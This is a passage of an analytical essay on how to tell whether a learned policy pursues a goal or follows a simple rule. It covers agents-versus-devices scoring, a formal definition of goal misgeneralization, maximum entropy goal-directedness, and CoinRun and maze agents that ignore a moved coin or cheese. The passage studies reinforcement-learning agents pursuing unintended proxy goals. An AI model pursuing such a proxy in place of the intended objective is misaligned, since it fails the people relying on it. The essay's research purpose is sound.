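The agent hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Suppose that k of its T moves are best moves for a given goal. Then

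P(moves | goal) = a × b / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. The factor a accounts for ties between best moves, such as a factor of 1/2 for each step at which the triangle took one of two equally good moves. The factor b does the same for mistakes, with a factor of 1/3 for each step at which the triangle took one of three wrong moves. The formula averages over all possible error rates. P(moves | agent) is then the average over the listed goals, weighted equally here.

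If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

These probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative natural logarithms, in units called nats. A lower score means a better prediction, and a score one nat lower means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better account |
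|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

Random guessing would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.7 nats on the circling path, so the four goals predict it worse than chance. An onlooker might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts its path far better than any of the four balloon goals. However, "avoid walls" was not on the list of goals, so the experiment did not compare it with the rule.

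In another test the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The device hypothesis scored 64.49 and the agent hypothesis 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the triangle counted as a device. This result depended on the assumption that agents never change goals. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes, the agent hypothesis improved to 30.30 on the same path.

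### Ten steps to the right

A small example shows how much the list of goals matters. Suppose that an agent takes ten steps to the right, with an empty square ahead of it each time, and so stays in a single context. The device formula gives

3! × 10! / 13! = 6 / (13 × 12 × 11) = 1/286

Predicting one step at a time gives the same number. The first move to the right has a probability of 1/4. After one such move, the next has a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Their product is 1/286.

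Now suppose the agent was heading for a goal that made each of the ten steps the only best move. The agent formula gives 1/11 for that goal. If the list also contains three goals that don't call for moving right, they add almost nothing to the average, which is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. If the list contains 400 goals and still only one fits, the average is about 1/4400.

| Goals on the list | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
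|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/44 | 1/286 | 87% |
| 26 | 1/286 | 1/286 | 50% |
| 400 | about 1/4400 | 1/286 | 6% |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. A longer list of goals lowers the weight of the goal that fits, because a match is weaker evidence when the observer would have accepted any of 400 goals. In a real grid the drop is usually smaller, since goals near or beyond the right one also fit some of the steps.

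More steps can again change which explanation is favoured. For n steps to the right and N possible goals, the odds in favour of an agent are (n + 2)(n + 3)/(6N). With 400 goals, they favour an agent from the 47th step. This seems wrong, because "always go right" is about the simplest rule there is, and a longer straight walk hardly makes it less plausible. The odds rise because the device formula treats the probabilities of all four moves as unknown, whereas the agent formula has only one unknown, the error rate. If a device instead had one preferred move in the context and made mistakes at an unknown rate, it would score 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 on a ten-step walk, and it would tie with an agent with four possible goals on a walk of any length.

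These choices matter less when the evidence is strong. Going from 4 goals to 400 lowers support for the agent hypothesis by at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the agent hypothesis led by 6.85 nats, so the probability that the triangle is an agent would still be about 90%. An observer can therefore try several reasonable lists of goals and check whether the conclusion changes.

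Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal list of devices, which contains every rule that a computer program can express and halves a program's weight for each additional bit. This avoids picking rules by hand, but some of the programs consist of a planner plus a goal, so the devices now include all the agents. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most the planner's length in extra bits, which limits how strong the evidence for a goal can be. Penalising programs for their running time as well would count against devices that contain planners, but then nearly everything might look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time planning takes. To correct for this, they suggest penalising long descriptions of goals twice as heavily. That may be sensible, but it adds another setting that affects the answer.

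### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison. Let τ be a trajectory, R a reward function and d a device, and let η be the weight that each reward function or device has beforehand. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule also shows which goals best explain the behaviour, since the probability of each goal R after the test is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). Shah and colleagues' looser definition doesn't require these calculations.

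They constructed the paths for their 20-by-20 grid check without training any network, and they counted every accessible square as a possible goal. The scores are again in nats:

| Kind of path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual goal from a random start | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Shortest route to the goal's old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
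| Random start, then a "capability failure" | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The capability failure is meant to represent a policy that has memorised one path. It moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that path, which it then follows to the end. Random guessing over 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 nats, almost exactly the device hypothesis's score, so that score does not indicate a memorised path. Neither hypothesis could predict the random moves, and the goal hypothesis did slightly worse.

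The result would be different if the experimenter started the memorising policy from its usual square. The policy would then walk the shortest route to the goal's usual location, as a policy pursuing the goal might, and would almost certainly count as an agent. If the experimenter had also moved the goal, the policy would get low reward and meet the definition of goal misgeneralization, even though it was only replaying memorised moves.

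The list of devices does not include memorised paths, only devices that react to the kind of square ahead and the last move. There are about a trillion possible lists of 20 moves, so giving them equal weight would impose a penalty of 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 nats on each. If there is only one shortest route, seeing the agent repeat it would not offset this penalty, because the goal predicts the repetition just as well. If several routes are equally short, an agent following a memorised path would take the same one every time, while an agent choosing freely among them would vary. Each repeat of the same route would then add ln 2 = 0.69 nats in favour of the memorised path for every choice between two equally good moves.

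The same problem affects the three-by-nine training grid from earlier. When only the coin moves to the top row, the replay (A), the rightward rule (B) and the policy that heads for the old place (C) all take six steps to the right. Because their trajectories are identical, the definition has to give them the same verdict. Under the formulas from *Agents and Devices*, the device hypothesis scores 1/84. If all 27 squares are possible goals, the agent hypothesis scores about 1/170, so none of the three policies has a misgeneralized goal. If only the coin's old and new places are possible goals, it scores about 1/14, so all three policies have one. To separate the policies, the test environment has to include other starting squares and blocks as well as moved coins.

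Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. Their definition is still useful because it makes clear that a claim of goal misgeneralization needs evidence both that the agent missed its target and that a goal predicts its behaviour better than the available rules do.

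### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that needs no list of devices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is a measure of how much better than chance a candidate goal predicts a policy's choices. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success that is possible at the goal, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.
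2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
3. Add up, over all decisions, the average of ln p(choice) − ln(1/number of options), where p is the probability that this policy gives to the agent's choice.

For a single decision, the policies in the first step give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain.

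In their example, a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, with each side equally likely. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best-predicting policy has β = ln 2, because e^β/(e^β + e^−β) is then 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. So

average log-probability = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

random guessing = ln 0.5 = −0.69

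MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Now consider a mouse that always goes right, whatever it sees. Its MEG for cheese depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese:

| How often the cheese is on the right | How often the mouse gets it | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.69 |
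| 90% of runs | 90% | 0.37 |
| Half of runs | 50% | 0 |
| Never | 0% | 0.69 |

In the first row, a mouse that ignores cheese gets the top score for pursuing it. Randomising the side reveals that the mouse isn't pursuing the cheese. A mouse that did pursue it would still score 0.69. The measure deliberately treats reliably avoiding something as just as goal-directed as reliably obtaining it, which explains the last row. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score instead.

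MEG compares a goal with random choice, not with a simple rule. The rule "go right" predicts this mouse perfectly in all four rows. A high MEG therefore shows that the behaviour is unlikely to match the goal by chance, but a reflex that leads to the goal can also produce a high MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues say that a MEG score depends on which variables the observer considers. If the observer allows any utility function over an agent's actions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. An observer who doesn't measure what the agent is pursuing may get a misleadingly low score. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

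They prove that if an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the agent's MEG for that variable is at least as high as its MEG for the outcome. In the training grid, the coin never moves, and the agent can reach it only by moving to the ninth square. Any policy there will therefore score at least as high for its position as for the coin, even policy D, which heads for the coin wherever it lies. MEG can't show that D's goal is the coin unless the coin's location varies.

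Their experiments show a related effect. They calculated MEG for perfect policies in a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the goal was a strip between one and four squares long. For the true goal, MEG was 37.8 with one square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. It was lower for the longer strips because reaching a larger target is less impressive. But when they used a search program to find the goal that best explained each policy, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies always went to the nearest part of the strip, so a narrower goal explained them better than the one the researchers had specified.

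MEG also measures a policy's goal-directedness only in the situations the policy encounters. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, which would bring it closer to the definition of agents by causal adaptation.

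### Every policy optimises something

All these measures face the earlier objection that every policy maximises some reward function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

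A stronger version of the objection rules out such ties. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for every deterministic policy there is some goal, in some imagined environment, for which that policy is the only optimal one. In their proof, any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. Goal-directed behaviours therefore do not form a special class that an observer could recognise. McGregor and colleagues say that tests like the comparison of agents and devices will have to overcome this difficulty.

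The comparison does have an answer, because it accounts for how many other goals of the same kind there are. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to make ten moves with four options each. Suppose the list of goals contains "make exactly these moves" for each sequence, with equal weights. Whatever the agent does, one of these goals will fit perfectly, but most of the others will fit badly. Averaged over the whole list, the agent formula gives the observed behaviour a probability of exactly 1/1,048,576, the same as random guessing. Including goals that merely copy the behaviour therefore doesn't improve the prediction, because the observer can pick out the right one only after seeing the behaviour.

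MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial goals in another way, by excluding the agent's actions from the variables that a goal can refer to. In a grid, for example, a goal can refer to squares but can't list the agent's moves. This works less well when an outcome is equivalent to an action, as with the mouse that chooses between left and right.

A third safeguard is to choose the goal first and then test it in new situations. The goal "get the coin" predicts what an agent will do in a layout that nobody has tried yet. Calling "make these ten moves" a goal adds nothing, because it predicts the same ten moves in the new layout, as the replay hypothesis does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent by such a goal would often be fruitful. They concede that their framework can't rank explanations by usefulness, but they suspect that limits on an agent's memory and reasoning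 may provide a way to do so.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing predictions. This test seems too weak to show whether an agent is replaying a path, because the agent's dynamics could be consistent with a goal even when replay is the better explanation.

### Is there an objective answer?

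Part of the case that Rajcic and Søgaard make against any objective measure of goal-directedness consists of examples in which pursuing a goal looks the same as behaving at random:

- A mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. No strategy is better than any other, so all of them are optimal.
- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It cannot move, so its "behaviour" is as good as any it could have produced.
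- A black hole takes the place of the cheese. The mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes.

They conclude from the first case that the definition, unless someone qualifies it, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

MEG is zero in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices could still lead to different states along the way. But if the goal is only to end up in the hole, every policy achieves it equally well. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance, so the score is zero however one draws the causal diagram. If the mouse prefers to fall in from the left, it has a different goal, which its choices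 can reveal.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because all behaviours in that grid provide equally little evidence. The example does show that MEG can miss a goal, since a hungry mouse searching the empty grid scores zero for cheese, and so does a mouse with no interest in it. To tell them apart, we can put the cheese within reach and see what happens, as we could with the keys for the person searching a drawer. Arghal and colleagues likewise test what an agent can do before drawing conclusions about its goals.

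The earlier problem of how finely to describe a goal, as with the mouse and its cheese, is harder. An experimenter can tell any two descriptions apart, but there is always a more specific one, such as winning a tennis match in under an hour instead of just winning it. MEG doesn't solve this, as its preference for a narrower strip in the windy grid shows. So an observer can't establish the one exact description of an agent's goal, only that one description predicts better than another. To explain why an agent missed a coin, it may be enough to compare "the coin" with "the old place".

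Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method assumes a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can quickly become intractable. This limits studies of interacting agents. In a laboratory test, though, the experimenter can often script the second mouse or freeze its policy, which makes it part of the first mouse's environment.

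Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They argue that any verdict about agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the observer draws the system's boundary, which causal variables they consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary but suggest that predictive power might be a principle for making them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

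That objection assumes that anything that depends on a frame is a matter of opinion. But speed depends on a frame, and two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Once observers agree on the goals, rules and range of situations to compare, which account predicts better is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is convincing if "objective" means that there is a single answer that doesn't depend on such choices. They mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the methods only where they fit, and they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided.

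The assumptions often matter less in a well-chosen test. Suppose an agent in the training grid starts one row lower than usual, moves up, and then moves right six times to the coin's old place. It could be heading for that place or following the rightward rule, and we assume that under either hypothesis it makes a mistake on 5% of its moves. If it is heading for the old place, up is one of two equally good first moves, so its probability is 0.95/2 = 0.475. If it is following the rule, up is one of three possible mistakes, so its probability is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The other six moves are equally likely under both hypotheses. The first move alone therefore favours the goal by about 28 to 1, or by about 150 to 1 if the mistake rate is 1%.

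## CoinRun: a goal, or a tendency to move right?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is the standard example of a learned proxy goal. Many accounts, including *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describe that goal as reaching the end of the level. The published results are good evidence that the agent wasn't replaying a stored sequence or looking for the coin. But one result is also evidence against reaching the end of the level being the goal, and none rules out a rule like policy B's, which is to move right whenever possible.

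### The experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

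Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its network was feedforward, so it chose each move from the current image alone. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this behavior from a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

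They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Even 2% made the agents much less likely to miss the coin in the test. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is an earlier account of these experiments, posted on a forum. A commenter there, adamShimi, noted that the 2% had cut the failures to about a third. This is a large effect for a small incentive. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 40% of the random levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% of the average reward.

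Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent also ignored the moved coin. When they trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agents later collected coins throughout the level.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so researchers need to know how many it would collect if it ignored them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

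In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points over so many levels. But the script does nothing to avoid monsters or lava, so it probably dies more often before reaching the coin.

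Shah and colleagues made a better comparison by testing the same agent with a visible coin and with an invisible one, so its skill at avoiding obstacles was the same in both conditions. The average rewards were nearly identical, which suggests that the coin had little or no effect on this agent.

An agent might also want coins but fail to recognise them away from the end wall. *Understanding RL Vision*, an interactive article about another CoinRun agent, provides tools for finding which objects a network detects. jbkjr and Langosco applied them to that agent. In ordinary levels, one internal feature seemed to detect coins. When the coins had been moved, several features responded to them, but in combination with saws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco found these results somewhat inconclusive, and Jacob Hilton commented that the test levels also came from a slightly different version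 of the game. An experimenter could test whether the wall matters by moving the coin together with a piece of wall like the one at the end. If the agent stopped there, its goal may have been "a coin beside a wall".

### The wall or the direction

If the coin wasn't the goal, the agent may have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. In an ordinary level these look the same, because the wall stops the agent either way. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. This result would be unlikely if the agent had more than about a 3% chance of stopping at the wall in each run.

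Policy C, which stays at the coin's old place, would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent kept going, as Policy B would have. This behavior is good evidence against the goal of being at the wall, but weaker evidence against the goal of touching it. Training runs ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so it never had to learn what to do afterward. An agent that only wanted to touch the wall would have succeeded on its way through, and that goal doesn't determine what it would do next. Still, the goal doesn't explain why the agent continued in the same direction every time, whereas "move right" predicts it.

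The test also revealed a mismatch between the network's two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws its next move from these probabilities. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, counting later rewards slightly less. Langosco and colleagues used a discount of 0.999 per time step, so a coin 100 steps away counts for 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of its full value. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. After training, the actor alone determines the moves, which need not lead to the situations that the critic rates highest.

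Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right. They conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor "move right".

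This disagreement matters because value estimates are a natural place to look for an agent's goal, and anyone who looked there would have wrongly predicted that this agent would stay at the wall. Value estimates could also mislead in the case of the agent from *Understanding RL Vision*. Its critic seemed to assign value to coins in ordinary levels, but when jbkjr and Langosco ran the same agent in levels with moved coins, it ignored them and went to the end.

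However, the disagreement between the actor and the critic doesn't show that the actor had no goal. The critic forecasts reward, and in training the reward always arrived beside the wall. The critic never received feedback about the area beyond the wall, so its low estimates there are extrapolations. Still, the result makes it less plausible that one representation of a goal controlled both outputs.

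### Evidence against a replay

The clearest evidence that CoinRun agents don't replay stored sequences is their success in new levels. *Understanding RL Vision* reports how this depends on the number of training levels, with two agents for each number:

| Training levels | New levels completed, first agent | New levels completed, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 73% |
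| 10,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels. The critic's estimate for such an agent rose smoothly during each level, which suggested that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. If the background looks different at every step, a network without memory can use the image itself as a step counter. So the lack of memory in Langosco and colleagues' network doesn't by itself rule out a replay. An agent that completes 99% of new levels can't be replaying stored sequences, because it has none for those levels.

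The agents' obstacle avoidance supports the same conclusion. *Understanding RL Vision* describes an edit to the agent's network that made it partly blind to buzzsaws. The edit raised the share of levels in which a saw killed the agent from 0.37% to 12.76%, and hardly changed its other failures. When the network was unedited but the saws were invisible, the share was 32.20%. The agent's jumps therefore depended on what it saw, not on a fixed schedule.

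None of this is evidence against a reactive rule. "Move right, and jump when there is a saw ahead" would also work in new levels, and it would also fail if the saws were invisible. Varying CoinRun's levels is a way to make agents learn robust strategies, as Langosco and colleagues say. But when all the levels run from left to right, they can teach a robust rule for moving right as easily as a goal.

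### Evidence against a reactive rule

There is little published data on the other criteria that could count against a rule. The main CoinRun experiments didn't test how the agent responds to being pushed off course. It does face small disturbances, because it draws its moves at random and sometimes gets an unlucky one. *Understanding RL Vision* attributes some deaths partly to such draws, though its agent failed only about one level in 200. But an agent can usually recover from a badly timed jump just by continuing right, so this success doesn't distinguish B from a policy with a goal. The permeable wall was more informative. It showed that the agent's final position had stayed constant in ordinary levels only because the wall held it there, so the agent wasn't controlling its position in the sense of Powers's test.

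Nobody appears to have tried outcome devaluation on a CoinRun agent, and a frozen one would fail it just as all four grid policies do. The closest experiment involves further training. Armstrong and colleagues ran a proprietary algorithm called ACE on 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. They chose the first and trained the agent on it for 100,000 time steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. After this training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. In one level where the standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall, the newly trained agent went back for the coin.

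Shah and colleagues count an agent as having a capability if a little extra tuning brings it out. By that definition, this result supports the view that the standard agent could have pursued the coin. It doesn't show that the extra training replaced one goal with another, because the training could equally have added "go towards a coin if one is in view" to an existing rule.

The formal comparison of agents and devices in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle the question either. They calculated it only for paths they had constructed in a grid, not for CoinRun. In their slides, they call the CoinRun policy goal-directed, but this is a judgement about its behaviour, not a result of the formula. Even if someone calculated it for CoinRun, the result would depend mainly on how likely each explanation was assumed to be beforehand, because "get as far right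 as possible" and "move right unless something is in the way" predict almost the same moves in most levels.

### Is "move right" a goal?

Langosco and colleagues anticipate the objection that moving right has no end state, and explain in a footnote that by "goal" they mean optimising behaviour in general, not only reaching particular states. This seems reasonable, since someone may want to earn as much as possible, or to sail as far west as the food allows, and neither aim includes a point at which to stop. The description is also useful, because a person who knows only that the agent "wants to get further right" can predict that it will jump over saws, cross pits and climb platforms in thousands of different levels. Hilton thinks reaching the end is clearly a better description of the agent's aim than getting the coin. This is surely right, but it doesn't address how either description compares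 with a rule.

By contrast, the definitions from Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel all require an outcome that a system reaches or maintains in different circumstances, and "further right" is not such an outcome. A defender of the goal interpretation can replace it with a quantity that the agent increases, such as its distance from the left edge. But in the published tests, the agent could always increase this distance by moving right and dealing with whatever was directly in front of it. It never had to move left first to get further right later. Without such a case, we can't use the goal to predict anything that we couldn't predict from the rule of moving right and dealing with obstacles.

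Researchers' terms for this behaviour reflect the same uncertainty. In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco called "move right" an action space proxy, meaning that the agent had substituted a simple pattern in its actions for the reward. The later paper calls it a directional proxy, which suggests movement through the level instead. The difference matters under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which excludes goals that refer to an agent's own actions. It would allow the goal of getting further right but not the goal of pressing the right-hand key. In every CoinRun experiment so far, pressing that key has been the way to get further right.

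If simplicity explains why the CoinRun agent ignored the coin, it is at least as good a reason to think the agent learned a rule, such as "move right", as to think it learned a goal. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training tends to find goals that a network can encode with fewer parameters, because more of the possible networks implement them. Training would therefore be more likely to find "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". But "move right" is simpler still, since it doesn't require the network to recognise the end of the level.

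The evidence supports the claim that the agent had a competent tendency to move right. It leaves open whether the agent was pursuing distance to the right. The claim that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level goes beyond the results and fits poorly with the permeable wall.

### Why new levels can only narrow the list

Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why an agent's behaviour in one environment is consistent with many goals. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y, but less, and pass through y only when that adds no steps. The paper calls this experimental unidentifiability, because the experiment can't distinguish reward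 functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Moving the walls can show whether the agent values y. For example, if it goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it values y as well as x.

In their notation, K(E, π) is the set of reward functions for which the observed policy π is optimal in environment E. After several experiments, the reward functions that remain are those in every set:

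K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ)

Testing an agent on more levels can rule out candidate goals but can't add new ones. In CoinRun, the agent's behavior on the original levels was consistent with valuing the coin, being at the wall or being far to the right. Moving the coin ruled out the first, and making the wall permeable ruled out the second, which no number of further levels with ordinary walls could have done.

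No experiment can reveal whether all of an agent's rewards have been multiplied by a positive number or increased by the same amount, because neither change affects how the agent should behave. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Apart from this ambiguity, an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments. Each one can offer the agent many choices between two states and so eliminate half of the candidates for the state it values most. With 1,000 states, ten experiments are enough to find that state. Further experiments let the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

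The method assumes that the agent has a reward function and behaves optimally, which is in doubt in CoinRun. The experiments can never rule out a constant reward function, because it fits any behaviour. If they rule out every other reward function, the agent might therefore be following a simple rule. But an agent with a real goal could produce the same result by making a few mistakes. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) allow for agents that choose with some randomness, and show that observing them in sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards up to a constant. But they also assume that the agent has a reward function.

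An agent may also have more than one goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that how they chose between these goals was often inexplicable. If the coin did attract Langosco and colleagues' agent slightly, "move right, with a weak preference for coins" might predict its behaviour better than either goal alone.

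### Experiments that would decide

The following table shows how an agent would behave in five tests under each of three goals and under a rule of moving right. In the last test, the path to the right is a dead end, so the agent has to go back left to get around it.

| Test | Coin | Being at the end wall | As far right as possible | Rightward rule | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved to the middle | Takes the coin | Runs past | Runs past | Runs past | Usually ran past unless the coin was in its way |
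| End wall permeable, coin moved | Takes the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through | Goes through | Went through, 114 of 114 |
| Start to the right of the coin | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right | No direct test known |
| Level mirrored, so that it ends on the left | Goes left | Goes left | Stays at the right | Stays at the right | None known |
| Dead end on the right | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round | Gets stuck | None known |

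Armstrong and colleagues came close to running the third test by accident. In one level, their standard agent passed the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it and no penalty for going back. Similarly, Shah and colleagues describe videos in which the agent reaches the end and stays there, unrewarded, until time runs out. This is further evidence against the coin as the agent's goal, but it fits the other three columns equally well.

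*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* mentions in a footnote that starting the agent away from the left edge, or using a level that doesn't end at the right edge, might separate "always travel to the right" from "go to the end". A mirrored level would make both changes. But the network has only seen levels that run the other way, so an agent that stayed put might just be confused by unfamiliar images. A clearer test would start the agent in the middle of a level, with ordinary obstacles on both sides and the usual end wall only on the left. If the agent still went right, confusion would be a less likely explanation.

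Only the dead end distinguishes a goal of getting far to the right from the rightward rule. Suppose the way round takes five moves to the left, and that under either hypothesis the agent departs from its usual policy on 5% of its moves. Each of these leftward moves then has a probability of up to 0.95 under the goal and at most 0.05 under the rule, so five in a row would favour the goal by about 19⁵, or 2.5 million to 1. As with the pocket in the grid, a longer rule could still fit the result, so the experimenter should use dead ends of many shapes and lengths that the agent never met in training.

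Getting stuck in a dead end would be weaker evidence. The agent sees only part of the level, so a network without memory might back out until the dead end was out of view and then run into it again. Shah and colleagues' agent would be a better subject because it has a memory. Training a second network of the same design on levels with dead ends would show whether the design can handle them. If the agent has a memory, an experimenter could also swap the left and right controls. An agent that had learned only to press the right-hand key would keep pressing it and move left, whereas one that was trying to get farther right might notice and switch keys.

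Testing agents on a few dozen CoinRun levels with dead ends is practical. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a much larger experiment, in which agents from more than 100 different training procedures were each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

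## Mazes, keys and imitation: other alleged proxy goals

CoinRun agents can always get further right by moving right, so the simple rule "move right" predicts most of what they do. In a maze, an agent often has to move away from a place to reach it. Some of the other reported proxy goals are therefore easier to distinguish from simple rules, although the evidence for them varies considerably.

### The top-right corner

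Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places in new mazes, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

The mazes were generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. That route usually runs down or left for part of the way, so an agent following a rule such as "go up if the way is clear, otherwise go right" would soon get stuck in a dead end. If the agent departs from its policy on 5% of its moves, each necessary step down or left is up to 19 times as likely under the goal of reaching the corner as under this rule. A stored sequence of moves would also fail, because every maze is different. The mazes also varied in size, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the size fixed in their own version.

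A better explanation without a goal would be that the agent always follows the wall on one side, since this rule eventually leads to every part of such a maze. But an agent following this rule would explore dead ends on the way and often reach the cheese before the corner. It would also have to know which direction it had just come from, which is hard for a network that has no memory and sees only the current image.

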